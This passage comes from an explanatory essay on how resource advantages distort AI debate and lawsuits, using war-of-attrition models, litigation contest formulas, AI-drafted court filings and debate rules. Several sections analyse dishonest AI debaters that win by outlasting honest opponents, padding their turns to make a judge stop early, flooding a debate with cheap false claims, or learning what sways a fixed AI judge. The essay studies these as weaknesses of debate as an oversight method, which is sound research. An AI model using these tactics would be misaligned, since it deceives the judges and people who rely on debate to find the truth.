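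In *Wars of Attrition*, Levin (2004) derives the same two-thirds result for a player who values the prize at 5 against one who values it at 10, and calls it "strange". There are good reasons to doubt that anyone would play this way. A player who is indifferent between staying and quitting has no reason to quit at exactly the rate that makes the opponent indifferent too. Bishop and colleagues also report a theorem by Reinhard Selten that rules out random strategies as evolutionarily stable in a wide class of contests where the contestants have different roles. Evolution would therefore be unlikely to settle on the balance in the table, and a training process that resembles evolution might not settle on it either.

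The same game has simpler equilibria in which one side quits immediately because it expects the other never to quit. The side that stays loses nothing by threatening to hold out, since it never has to do so. Either side can be the one expected to stay, so the stronger side may be the one that quits.

Maynard Smith showed that an irrelevant difference can decide which side gives way. If newcomers always retreat from earlier arrivals, no animal gains by doing otherwise, even if arriving first makes an animal no better at waiting. The roles of proposer and critic could work the same way in a debate. Proposers who expected critics never to give up would concede whether or not their answers were right.

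A known spending limit can also end the contest at the start. Levin points out that a player certain to drop out later would be sure to lose, so it would do better to drop out at the beginning and save the cost. A debater may therefore lose without spending any money if both sides know it would run out first.

### When each side knows only its own strength

The models become more realistic when neither side knows how much the other is willing to endure. In *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, Nalebuff and Riley (1985) consider contestants who know how much they value the prize but know only the range of values their opponent might place on it.

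Suppose every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and time costs 1 per unit. There is an equilibrium in which both sides follow the same rule and those with higher values wait longer. Take a side with value *v* that has outlasted every opponent with a lower value. The chance that its opponent's value lies in the next small band, of width *dv*, is *dv*/(1 − *v*). Beating that band is worth *v* times this chance, and in equilibrium the extra waiting costs exactly that much. Adding up the waiting from zero gives

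*T*(*v*) = −*v* − ln(1 − *v*).

A side that values the prize at 0.5 waits until 0.19, and one that values it at 0.9 waits until 1.40. The side with the higher value always wins, so the odd result disappears. On average, a side that values the prize at *v* also gains *v*²/2, and the two sides together spend only half of what the prize is worth to the winner.

But Nalebuff and Riley found that this is one of infinitely many equilibria. In the others, one side is aggressive and the other is timid, even though their values come from the same range. In one of them, an aggressive side that values the prize at 0.5 waits as long as a timid side that values it at 0.9. The aggressive side wins 82% of contests in that equilibrium. These equilibria require only a visible difference between the two sides, even one that doesn't affect what either can gain or lose.

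Private information therefore allows the expected result but doesn't guarantee it. In *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1986) obtain a single equilibrium by also assuming that each of two firms might have costs so low that it would stay in the market forever, whatever its rival did. Each firm knows its own costs and comes to believe its rival's are lower the longer the rival stays. Nalebuff and Riley make a similar change by supposing that an animal may become enraged and fight to the death. If the two sides' values come from the same range, the only remaining equilibrium is one in which both sides follow the same rule and the side with the higher value wins.

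Theorists still disagree about how general this remedy is. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, argue that it selects a single equilibrium only if there is an upper limit on how much a contestant could value the prize. They report that David Myatt obtains a single equilibrium without that restriction. The condition could matter for AI because it applies to the reward for winning relative to the cost of continuing. The reward has an upper limit, but the ratio has none if the cost can be arbitrarily close to zero.

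### Winning by reputation

A small chance that a player will never concede matters much more when one side is known to be weaker. In *Reputation and Patience in the “War of Attrition”*, Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson (1986) showed that giving each player a small chance of irrationally refusing to concede can single out the equilibrium in which the weaker player concedes immediately.

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models two people dividing a sum of money. Each may be a stubborn type who demands a fixed share and refuses anything less. An ordinary bargainer can pretend to be stubborn. The longer they hold out, the more likely it seems that they really are stubborn, but giving in reveals that they were pretending.

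Under Levin's version, the earlier example keeps its cost-to-prize ratios of 2 for the honest side and 1 for the dishonest side, but each side now has a 1% chance of being stubborn. After the start, ordinary players must quit at the same rates as before, 1 per hour for the honest side and 2 for the dishonest side. At those rates, the dishonest side would have to hold out for 2.3 hours to prove that it was stubborn, and the honest side for 4.6 hours.

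Both sides have to reach that point together. If the dishonest side proved itself first, an ordinary honest debater would give up at that moment. The dishonest side would see this coming and stop quitting shortly beforehand, which would upset the balance. The honest side therefore has to make up the difference at the start, by quitting immediately often enough that staying in is already strong evidence of stubbornness. The required probability is

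1 − 0.01 × 0.01^(−1/2) = 0.9.

The honest side quits immediately 90% of the time. Overall, it wins about 7% of the time, compared with 67% when neither side can be stubborn. Making stubbornness rarer strengthens the effect. If each side has only a 0.1% chance of being stubborn, the honest side quits immediately 97% of the time.

A better reputation for stubbornness can outweigh higher costs. If the honest side has a 20% chance of being stubborn and the dishonest side has a 1% chance, the dishonest side quits immediately 75% of the time, even though its costs are half the honest side's. The two reputations balance when the honest side's chance is 10%. In Abreu and Gul's model, a bargainer is also stronger when the opponent is impatient, and weakens its own position by demanding too much.

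Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people imitate stubbornness. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2008) introduced obstinate bargainers into a laboratory version of the game, and the other participants copied their behaviour.

Reputation can outweigh real strength. In *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, Myatt (2005) studies contestants who privately know how much they value the prize. Their values come from different ranges, so one side looks weaker before the contest begins. If the difference is clear enough and the chance of being forced to fight forever is tiny, the side that looks weaker almost always quits at once, even when it values the prize more. If that chance is larger, it quits quickly but not instantly. In *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition* (2025), Myatt adds that uncertainty about a contestant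 tends to make it stronger, because its strength depends mostly on how likely it is to value winning extremely highly.

For example, suppose refutation usually takes honest debaters a lot of effort, but one of them has a reply to the claim at hand that takes little. Its opponent still expects it to be weak, and so holds out. In a pure war of attrition, the honest debater may quit anyway, because having a good reply doesn't win it the prize.

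### What being right changes

None of these calculations depends on which side is correct. Being right helps a side only if it lowers the cost of continuing, raises the value of winning, or makes the opponent believe that it has done either. The table shows how the honest side's chance of winning changes with its costs when the dishonest side's cost-to-prize ratio is 1.

| Honest side's cost-to-prize ratio | Honest side wins if nobody can be stubborn | Honest side wins if each has a 1% chance of being stubborn |
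|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 7% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 93% |

The middle column uses the doubtful equilibrium in which both sides quit at random. In the more plausible right-hand column, the side with lower costs nearly always wins.

Honesty could reduce the effort of debating, because an honest debater can look up evidence instead of inventing it and doesn't have to keep a false story consistent. But if refuting a false claim always took ten times as much effort as making it, as in Brandolini's ratio, and each side had a 1% chance of being stubborn, the honest side would quit immediately 98% of the time. Either side could also have more to gain from winning. A company defending a false claim about its main product may have much more at stake than the scientist who disputes it.

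In these models, a side's endurance usually depends on the cost of each additional hour relative to the prize. Total wealth matters only if one side might run out. Ghemawat and Nalebuff (1985) found that in a shrinking industry where firms have the same unit costs, the largest firm leaves first. Similarly, a large AI model that costs more per reply could have less endurance than a small one, even if it argues better.

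### Who has a reason to quit in an AI debate?

A trained debater usually faces a different problem from the contestants in these models. It has a fixed number of turns and isn't penalized for each word it uses within its limit. It doesn't automatically lose by stopping early, because a judge still decides, but continuing might persuade the judge, so even a case that seems hopeless is worth arguing to the end.

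Eriksson, Lindgren and Lundh note in *War of attrition with implicit time cost* that waiting forever is an equilibrium when players lose nothing by prolonging the contest. The critics in DeepMind's training runs behaved much as this would suggest, rarely conceding by the end of training.

A small charge for each turn wouldn't necessarily change this. Suppose six turns remain, the charge is 1% of the prize per turn, and a dishonest debater has a 10% chance of winning the verdict. The remaining charges total 6% of the prize and the expected winnings are 10%, so the debater continues. A fixed end also makes the random quitting in the basic model less likely. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988) found in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* that equilibria with random quitting are most likely when the contest has no time limit or the two sides are alike.

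Waiting can hurt a contestant even when there is no direct penalty for it. In the model by Eriksson and colleagues, contestants play one contest after another. Those who wait longer win more often but play fewer contests, and a contestant who waits forever scores nothing per hour. Debate training could create the same pressure if it let debaters choose when to stop and rewarded them per hour of computing instead of per debate. Their stopping times might not stabilize, though. In the model's simulations, waiting times kept rising and falling when the loser of each contest received 10% as much as the winner, but settled down when the loser received 30%.

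The war-of-attrition model fits better when an AI system argues with a person outside a formal debate, such as in an unmoderated online discussion. The person gives up time and gets tired, while the system may lose nothing by continuing and never stop. In Levin's terms, the probability that the system is a stubborn type is close to 100% instead of 1%. If outlasting the system is the only way to win, the person should quit immediately, even if they are right. If there is a judge, however, the person only needs to expose one serious error before the judge decides.

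Judges can also quit. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, only the judge was penalized for extra rounds and so had a reason to stop. The judge wasn't competing for the prize, so the equations above don't predict the winner. But a debater who is ahead might encourage the judge to stop by filling its turns with uninformative material. The judge would then expect to learn little from another round and might stop before the opponent made its best argument.

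An AI agent has no reason of its own to save money, but the company running it pays for the computing and may withdraw it from a long debate. How long the agent keeps arguing can then depend on the company's costs relative to the prize. Lawsuits work similarly, since clients pay their lawyers for as long as a case continues and can end it by settling.

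## Why can a richer party win a lawsuit it should lose?

Unless the parties settle or one of them gives up, a lawsuit ends when a court rules. Money can therefore help by changing what the court believes, since it pays for research, witnesses and better briefs. Economists model this with a contest success function, a formula that gives each side's chance of winning from its effort and the merit of its case. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, applied one to lawsuits. In a simple form,

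odds that the right side wins = merit odds × (right side's effort / wrong side's effort)^*m*.

The merit odds are the right side's odds of winning when both sides make the same effort, and *m* measures how strongly the result responds to effort. With merit odds of 3 to 1 and equal effort, the right side wins 75% of the time. If *m* is 1 and the wrong side doubles its effort, the odds fall to 1.5 to 1 and the right side wins 60% of the time.

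### How much each side spends

Each side chooses its effort by comparing the cost of a little more with the extra chance of winning. Let *p* be the right side's chance of winning, *V* the amount at stake for each side, *x* the right side's effort and *c* its cost per unit of effort. A small increase in effort raises *p* at the rate *mp*(1 − *p*)/*x*. The right side stops when the value of that increase equals its cost, which gives

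*cx* = *mp*(1 − *p*)*V*.

The left-hand side of this condition is the money the right side spends. The wrong side's condition has its own effort and unit cost on the left but the same right-hand side, so both parties spend the same amount. Each party's effort is therefore inversely proportional to its unit cost. If effort costs the wrong side a fifth as much, it makes five times the effort. The right side's odds of winning become 3 × 1/5 = 0.6, so it wins only 37.5% of the time.

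Here, both parties spend the same amount, about 23% of what is at stake, but one gets five times as much for its money. For example, a company whose own lawyers have defended the same kind of claim fifty times can reuse most of the work, while a person suing it for the first time pays a lawyer to start from scratch.

Higher stakes have the same effect as lower costs. *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure* (Katz, 1988) shows that a party's best level of effort depends on the ratio of its stakes to its costs, and that the side with the better case can still be less likely to win. A manufacturer that expects thousands of similar claims may have far more at stake in one ruling than the person suing it.

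The formula so far assumes that both sides can afford what they want to spend. In a claim for $100,000 with merit odds of 3 to 1, an *m* of 1 and equal unit costs, each side would like to spend $18,750. If the right side has only $5,000, the wrong side's best response is to spend about $23,700, and the right side's chance of winning falls from 75% to 39%. The wrong side spends more when its opponent runs short of money because, as Katz found, heavy spending by the side that is ahead discourages the other.

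### What makes a court sensitive to spending

The table shows how strongly the outcome depends on *m* when the merit odds are 3 to 1 and the wrong side's unit costs are a fifth of the right side's.

| *m* | Right side's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 57% |
| 0.68 | 50% |
| 1 | 37.5% |

There is no standard value of *m* for real courts, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate how often courts decide cases wrongly.

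Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009), in *Persuasion as a Contest*, derive formulas of this kind from how a court might weigh evidence. Each side turns money into evidence, and the side with the truth gets stronger evidence for the same money. The court updates its beliefs by comparing the strength of each side's evidence, without considering how much either side spent. Skaperdas and Vaidya point out that such a court can go wrong, because the bigger spender isn't necessarily the side with the truth.

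In their version, *m* is the court's sensitivity to evidence, and it applies to the truth as well as to money. In the example, the odds become (3 × 1/5)^*m*. Lowering *m* from 1 to 0.5 raises the right side's chance from 37.5% to only 44%, and no lower value can raise it above 50%, because a court that is less sensitive to evidence decides more nearly at random.

If *m* is low because extra spending produces less and less useful evidence, the result is better, since the merit odds keep their full weight, as in the table. *m* is low for this reason when a dispute depends on one document that anyone can read, or when a neutral expert can run a decisive test. It is probably high when the dispute is over which of two hired experts sounds more credible. Reformers who want to help the right side should therefore try to make extra spending less productive without making judges less responsive to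 good evidence.

Spending is more decisive when the judge is predictable. Skaperdas and Vaidya consider a court that finds against the defendant whenever its estimate of guilt passes a fixed threshold. If both sides know exactly what the court believed beforehand, the side whose evidence is just strong enough is certain to win. If they are unsure, extra evidence only raises their chances. A high threshold also handicaps the accuser. Under one of their formulas, if the court had to be 95% sure, an accuser with equal resources and the merits 3 to 1 in their favor would win only 14% of the time.

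There may also be a limit to how much extra effort can help. Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, assume that a party can turn the weak parts of its opponent's arguments to its own advantage. Suppose 90% of the right side's argument is solid and 60% of the wrong side's is. The right side then wins at least 40% of the time, however much effort the wrong side makes, because the other 40% of the wrong side's argument works against it. With five times the right side's effort, the wrong side wins about 52% of cases instead of 62.5%. This is a milder version of the one-flaw rule in debate, since more argument also gives the opponent more to attack.

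### When rivals bring out the truth

The parties' effort can also help the court, which would otherwise have to rely on someone with less reason to search for evidence. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue that two partisans can be cheaper to motivate than one neutral investigator. Suppose an investigator is paid whenever the evidence changes the decision. After finding strong evidence for one side, the investigator has no reason to look for evidence for the other, because finding both could leave the decision unchanged. Two advocates who are each paid for winning don't have this problem.

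The argument holds only if the reward is large enough to cover each advocate's search costs. If a search costs $10,000 and raises the chance of winning by 25 percentage points, winning must be worth at least $40,000. If another advocate's search costs $50,000 and raises the chance by the same amount, winning must be worth at least $200,000. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, note that Dewatripont and Tirole let the decision-maker commit to payments that depend on the outcome. A judge in a lawsuit generally can't do this. The reward is the amount in dispute, which may be too small to pay for the search that would reveal the truth.

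Rivalry between the parties can correct even a judge who doesn't notice that the evidence is one-sided. *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models a jury that starts out biased and treats the evidence it sees as a random sample, although each side has presented only what helps it. If both sides choose to produce evidence, the jury still reaches the decision it would have made with full information.

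A coin that lands heads 75% of the time shows how this can happen. One party wants the jury to think heads are likely and shows it only heads, while the other shows it only tails. Each flip costs both parties the same. Heads come up three times as often as tails, so a head costs a third as much to find. By the rule derived above, the parties spend equal amounts, so the jury sees three heads for every tail and correctly concludes that the chance of heads is 75%. If the jury starts out leaning towards tails, the party looking for heads gains more from each head it shows, so it produces enough extra heads to cancel the bias.

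This correction works only if both parties pay the same for each flip. If a flip costs the tails party a fifth of what it costs the heads party, the jury sees only 0.6 heads for every tail and estimates the chance of heads at 37.5%, the same figure as before. Froeb and Kobayashi's result is a good reason to have two sides, but it doesn't protect a party whose evidence costs more to produce. The correction also fails if one side can't afford to produce any evidence or expects to gain too little from it to try.

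A laboratory experiment reported in *Information Gatekeepers* supports the assumption about costs. Adversaries gathered more evidence when their own costs were low and their opponent's were high. They were also more likely to search too much than too little.

Letting the parties question each other doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Fluet and Lanzi's *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* studies a cross-examiner who tries to persuade the court that the other side has withheld something relevant. Without suitable safeguards, this kind of cross-examination makes the court's decisions worse. Cross-examination in AI debate is narrower because it only directs the judge to a single step.

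### Do richer parties win more often?

Marc Galanter's 1974 article *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* is the classic account of unequal litigants. It contrasts "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, with "repeat players" such as insurers and landlords. Repeat players write the contracts before any dispute arises, build up expertise and know the officials. They can also settle cases that might set a bad precedent and fight those that might set a useful one. In the formula, they often have both lower unit costs and higher stakes. Repeat players are usually richer, but Galanter's argument depends on their experience as well as their wealth.

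Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues (1987) later tried to measure the advantage. They studied a century of rulings by American state supreme courts and found that stronger parties tended to beat weaker ones, but usually by a small margin. This is weaker evidence that money wins than the formula might suggest. The finding is also hard to interpret, because most disputes never reach a ruling, let alone an appeal.

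Suppose an insurer receives 60 valid claims and 40 invalid ones. It settles 50 of the valid claims and goes to trial on the other 10 and all 40 invalid ones. If the court never makes a mistake, the insurer wins 40 of the 50 trials, or 80%. A researcher who looked only at trials might conclude that the insurer's money had influenced the court.

The same selection can hide an advantage. Waldfogel's *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation* compares two accounts of why cases reach trial. If cases reach trial because the plaintiff (the party suing) happens to be more optimistic than the defendant, the plaintiff's win rate tends towards 50% as trials become rarer, whatever the share of good claims. If one side knows more than the other and goes to trial only when it expects to win, the rate tends towards 0% or 100%. *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models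 and the Plaintiff's Win Rate* (Gelbach, 2013) breaks the win rate down into what each side believes, how often plaintiffs with those beliefs actually win, and which disputes the parties choose to litigate, any of which can cause a difference in win rates.

To test convincingly whether money helps a party win a lawsuit it should lose, researchers would need to know who was right in each case, or randomly assign legal help to people with similar cases. Comparing the win rates of rich and poor parties does neither.

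### Making the other side pay

Many of money's advantages arise before a judge considers the merits. In *A model in which suits are brought for their nuisance value* (1985), David Rosenberg and Steven Shavell explain how even a plaintiff who would never go to trial can profit from suing. Suppose filing a baseless claim for $100,000 costs $1,000, and the defendant must spend $10,000 to answer it or lose by default. The plaintiff plans to drop the case if the defendant answers. But if the defendant has to spend the $10,000 before the plaintiff drops the case, it would rather settle for $5,000, and the plaintiff makes $4,000.

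A nuisance plaintiff can win without being richer than the defendant if its claim costs less to make than to answer. A debater under a word limit can do something similar by making many false claims that take more words to rebut than to state. Unlike the debater, the plaintiff wins without persuading anyone.

A richer party can also exploit discovery, the stage at which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. A request that takes an hour to write can require weeks of searching through files, and in the United States the party that has to search usually pays for it. If a request costs $1,000 to make and $10,000 to answer, two requests are enough to use up an opponent's $20,000. Katz sets aside the possibility that a litigant might make an unnecessary request to force the opponent to spend. He argues that the threat isn't credible, because the litigant would no longer want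 to continue once the opponent had responded as hoped. This reasoning assumes that the opponent can keep paying, but a litigant whose opponent has run out of money doesn't have to continue.

Tobacco companies used this approach against smokers who sued them. In a 1988 memo, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds credited the company's success in a group of cases to making its opponents spend all their money, instead of spending all its own. The memo describes the company's aggressive discovery and how hard it was on lawyers who worked alone. This is one side's account of why those plaintiffs gave up, and they may also have expected to lose. But it shows that a well-funded defendant tried to win by exhausting its opponents.

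Some plaintiffs sue mainly to silence a critic. Lawyers call these cases SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation). When a bomb killed the Maltese journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia in 2017, she was facing more than 40 libel suits. A plaintiff can lose every such case and still get what it wants if the journalist stops publishing. Even a perfectly accurate judge can't prevent this, because the harm comes from having to defend the case.

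### What legal remedies can fix

Since 2015, US federal rules have limited discovery to material that is relevant and proportional to the needs of the case. Judges consider the amount at stake, both sides' resources, their access to the information, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. This limits requests that cost far more to answer than they are worth, but it can also protect the wrong side. Someone suing over a dangerous product may need the manufacturer's internal records, and the manufacturer can call the search disproportionate because it has so many of them. The judge then has to estimate the value of documents that nobody outside the company has seen.

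Another remedy is to make the loser pay the winner's legal costs. English courts usually make the loser pay much of them, while in the United States each side normally pays its own. The loser-pays rule helps against nuisance suits because a defendant who expects to recover the $10,000 has no reason to settle a baseless claim, but it fails if the plaintiff can't pay.

In cases that reach trial, the loser-pays rule encourages more spending because a side that expects to win also expects its opponent to pay the bill. Osório and Luppi report that under the usual contest formula, with an *m* of 1, spending grows without limit and no case reaches trial. The formula has a workable solution when *m* is below 0.5. If the loser pays everything, the odds of winning equal the odds under the ordinary American rule raised to the power 1/(1 − *m*). The table uses merit odds of 3 to 1 and an *m* of 0.4.

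| Right side's unit costs compared with the wrong side's | Right side wins if each pays its own costs | Right side wins if the loser pays |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 75% | 86% |
| 5 times as high | 61% | 68% |
| 50 times as high | 39% | 31% |

The loser-pays rule therefore increases whichever advantage is already larger. If the right side's costs are five times the wrong side's, a plaintiff with a false claim would expect to lose money and wouldn't sue. If they are 50 times as high, a plaintiff with a true claim wouldn't sue. These calculations also assume that both sides care only about their average gain. Someone who could lose their home by losing the case has a further reason to give up, even with a strong claim.

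Length limits are simpler. US federal appeal courts generally limit a party's main brief to 13,000 words, which saves the judges time and stops a large legal team from winning through volume. But the limit doesn't restrict the research behind the brief. A rich party can still pay ten lawyers to find the best 13,000 words, much as a debater can write many drafts and submit one. A length limit should therefore lower *m* in the formula, but not to zero.

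The EU's 2024 directive on abusive lawsuits protects people who speak out on matters of public interest from cases that punish them through the litigation itself. A defendant can ask the court to dismiss a manifestly unfounded claim early, and the plaintiff then has to substantiate it. Courts can also make the plaintiff provide security for the defendant's costs, order it to pay those costs if the case proves abusive, and impose penalties. Early dismissal is probably the most valuable of these for a journalist with little money, because it can end the case before the expensive stages begin.

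The directive covers only civil cases with a cross-border element, so it doesn't protect a journalist sued by a local politician over a purely domestic matter. It also can't help much against a claim that is weak but not manifestly unfounded. Member states had until May 2026 to put it into national law, so there is little evidence yet of its effects.

### AI-written court filings

AI has made it cheaper for people who can't afford a lawyer to produce legal claims, which could narrow the advantage of richer parties. Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) examines more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For nearly two decades, people without lawyers were involved in about 11% of new cases. In the 2025 fiscal year the share reached 16.8%, or 41,490 cases, compared with an average of about 23,000 a year before 2023. eDiscovery Today's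 *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports another 29,323 cases for 2026 up to May.

AI seems to explain a large part of this. Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector on 200 complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) from each year. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, 10.5% of those from 2025 and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample contained too few complaints by people without lawyers, so the share of their complaints that would be flagged could be higher.

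In *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) compared these cases with petitions from prisoners, who presumably have much less access to chatbots. By 2025 the share of cases without a lawyer had risen 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 points after allowing for an earlier trend. The share rose most where people have to write their own complaint. In civil rights cases, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer went from 26% to 38%. In California's small-claims courts, where the complaint is a one-page form, filings didn't rise. This pattern is what we would expect if chatbots made complaints easier to write, but it could have other causes. The researchers work for micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI.

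Easier filing hasn't brought more success per case. Shah and Levy found that people without lawyers still clearly won fewer than 1% of the cases that ended within 180 days. The share of these cases that settled went from about 20% before AI to 23% afterwards, and the share dismissed went from 60% to 63%. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy says it is unclear whether people are getting more justice in any substantive sense.

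Polished writing doesn't appear to help. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, used vocabulary and sentence patterns to identify complaints that AI had probably helped to write. Among freely written complaints in two large case categories, the flagged ones had a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words, compared with 4.4 for the others. But judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases and 53.6% of the others. The flagged plaintiffs also won slightly less of the cases that reached judgment, although they had only 47 such cases, too few to show a difference. People who rely on AI may have weaker claims to begin with, so the comparison doesn't show that AI harmed them.

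These results suggest that judges aren't easily impressed by the number of citations, but the extra text still takes work to check. In Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*, federal magistrate judge Vera Scanlon describes better complaints from people without lawyers, but also a brief that seemed sensible until she found that it cited nonexistent cases.

Both sides now seem to be producing more. Shah and Levy counted the entries on each case's docket, the court's running list of filings and orders, over its first 180 days. By mid-2025 the average had risen from 16.9 to 23.3 in cases with an unrepresented party, and from 18.2 to 22.5 in other cases. The spending rule derived earlier predicts something similar. If AI halves both sides' unit costs, each side spends the same money and files twice as much, so the court has twice as much to read and the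 odds don't change. A cheaper way of making arguments helps the poorer side win only if it cuts that side's costs by a larger factor than the other side's.

The data on settlements are harder to interpret. Among cases without a lawyer that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some of these plaintiffs probably had good claims that they couldn't afford to bring before. Others may have been paid because settling was cheaper than defending the case, as in a nuisance suit. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that employment suits by people without lawyers rose by 49% in 2025. It describes these plaintiffs as a costly new opponent for large law firms, but the cost of the suits to employers doesn't show whether the claims were valid.

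The poorest plaintiffs have benefited less than others. Cohen-Sasson found that, among plaintiffs without lawyers, the share with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Given the overall growth in filings, this implies that cases with a waiver rose by about 31% and cases without one by about 72%.

When lawsuits become cheaper to file, a large institution can face many more of them. According to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*, federal cases filed without a lawyer in Vermont jumped from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in 2024. Nearly all the new ones asked a court to make the immigration agency decide a long-delayed application. Online guides recommended drafting the complaint with Microsoft Copilot and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to check it. Such a plaintiff may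 have a simple, valid complaint that would not have justified the usual legal fees. But if agencies can't answer claims as cheaply as people can file them, they could fall behind even when the claims are weak.

### Where the comparison with AI debate fails

The biggest difference between lawsuits and AI debates is that lawsuits can settle. Most lawsuits end without a ruling, and much of a richer party's advantage comes from making it too expensive for the other side to wait for one. A debater can't pay its opponent to concede or file a discovery request that costs its opponent a month's income. If the debate has a fixed length, the judge gives a verdict whether or not the debaters want one. Nuisance suits and suits against critics therefore have no close equivalent in a formal AI debate.

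Litigants spend their own money, but in AI debate a developer normally pays for both debaters and decides how much computation each one gets. Debaters have little reason to stop before they reach their computation limits, so the effort ratio in the formula depends on those limits instead of each side's finances. The developer also chooses the reward for winning, so Dewatripont and Tirole's argument for advocates fits AI debate better than it fits most lawsuits.

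Even without private money, debaters with equal budgets may not be able to produce equal amounts of argument. If a convincing false argument takes a fifth as much computation as a convincing true one, the dishonest debater can produce five times as much argument on the same budget. With merit odds of 3 to 1 and an *m* of 1, the honest debater again wins only 37.5% of the time.

The test with unequal budgets described earlier could measure *m* for AI debate without the selection problems that make court records hard to interpret. If an honest debater won 80% of the time with an equal budget and 67% with half its opponent's budget, halving its budget would have halved its odds of winning from 4 to 2, so *m* would be 1.

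That measurement might not stay accurate for long. A lawyer faces many judges over a career and can only guess what will persuade the next one, but a debater in training may face the same AI judge thousands of times and learn exactly what sways it. In Skaperdas and Vaidya's model, certainty about the judge can turn a small advantage in evidence into a guaranteed win, so *m* could rise as training continues.

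## Which rules reduce the advantage of resources, and what do they cost?

Each rule proposed for AI debate limits a particular resource and leaves others unrestricted, just as a word limit on legal briefs restricts how much a large legal team can write but not how much it can spend on research. Each rule also puts someone at a disadvantage, often the honest side.

| Rule | What it limits | Who bears the cost |
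|---|---|---|
| Equal word limits | Volume | The side whose points take longer to explain |
| More words for the side that refutes | The advantage of making cheap claims | The judge, and anyone facing baseless objections |
| Scores corrected for length | The reward for padding | A side with a long but sound case |
| Committing to an answer first | Changing the story as the debate goes on | A debater who discovers a mistake |
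| One refuted claim loses | Floods of weak claims | An honest debater who slips |
| Questions chosen by the judge | The value of prepared material | The judge, who has to ask something useful |
| A deposit for each claim | The number of false claims | Honest people with little money |

### Word limits and length corrections

Limiting critiques was enough to fix DeepMind's training runs. But equal limits favor whichever side can make its points in fewer words. In the earlier example, a false claim took 20 words to make and 80 to refute, so the honest side needed four times its opponent's word limit to answer every claim.

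A designer could give the critic four times as many words as the proposer, but nobody knows in advance whether the critic is honest. When the proposer is right, the extra words go to a dishonest critic. With 800 words, the critic can make 40 baseless objections of 20 words each, and the proposer would need 3,200 words to answer them.

Tying the word allowance to claims instead of roles is safer. If each claim gives the opponent 80 words to answer it, a debater who makes ten false claims gives its opponent 800 words. The replies need a limit too, because an 80-word reply has room for four new 20-word claims. If each of those allowed another 80-word reply, each round could be four times as long as the last. Allowing only one new claim per reply would prevent this, but a debater could still lengthen the debate by making many claims at the start, and the judge would have to read it all.

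Designers can also correct the judge's score for length. They measure how much the judge favors padding, using padded answers like Soumik's, and subtract that amount. Suppose doubling an argument's length with padding raises the natural logarithm of its odds of winning by 0.4. A debater that writes four times as much as an equally good opponent then gains 0.8 and wins 69% of the time. Subtracting 0.8 brings this back to 50%.

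The correction can penalize good arguments if designers estimate it from ordinary debates, where longer arguments often contain more evidence. That estimate might be 0.7 instead of 0.4 because it includes the value of the evidence, and debaters would then lose credit for adding useful evidence. Even an accurate correction adjusts only for word count, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims mattered more. Debaters could respond by packing more claims into the same space. Designers would also have to keep measuring the bias during training, as debaters learn which kinds of length still help them win.

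### Committing to an answer in advance

The 2018 proposal included a test of commitment, using pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that Irving and colleagues trained to recognise a digit from a few of its bright pixels. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels. Two players who could see the whole picture then took turns revealing pixels. One tried to make the judge choose the true digit, and the other a false one. Neither player could fake a pixel, but the liar could pick misleading ones.

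| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar can adapt | Debate, liar commits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

A committed liar had to name its false digit before anyone revealed a pixel. A liar that could adapt won if the judge chose any wrong digit, so it could start with pixels that fit several digits and see which one convinced the judge.

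Commitment also removed most of the advantage of moving second. With six pixels, the honest player beat an adaptable liar 67.4% of the time when moving first and 81.5% when moving second. Against a committed liar, the figures were 87.4% and 90.4%.

The committed liar still had nine chances to win, because the researchers played a separate game for each possible lie and gave the liar the win if any of them succeeded. The players chose each move by simulating 10,000 continuations, which involves some luck, so taking the best of nine results favors the liar, as best-of-N does. The researchers reduced this effect by averaging three runs for each lie. Without the averaging, the honest player's win rate with six pixels fell only from 88.9% to 87.7%. Switching between lies helped the liar much more than picking the best one.

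Most of the lies that still worked were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect the ban on showing dark pixels was responsible. Without the ban, an honest player could have disproved an 8 by revealing a dark pixel where the 8 would have a stroke. A rule that limits evidence can therefore protect some lies. The experiment is weak evidence about people reading arguments, because every pixel shown was accurate and the judge was a simple classifier.

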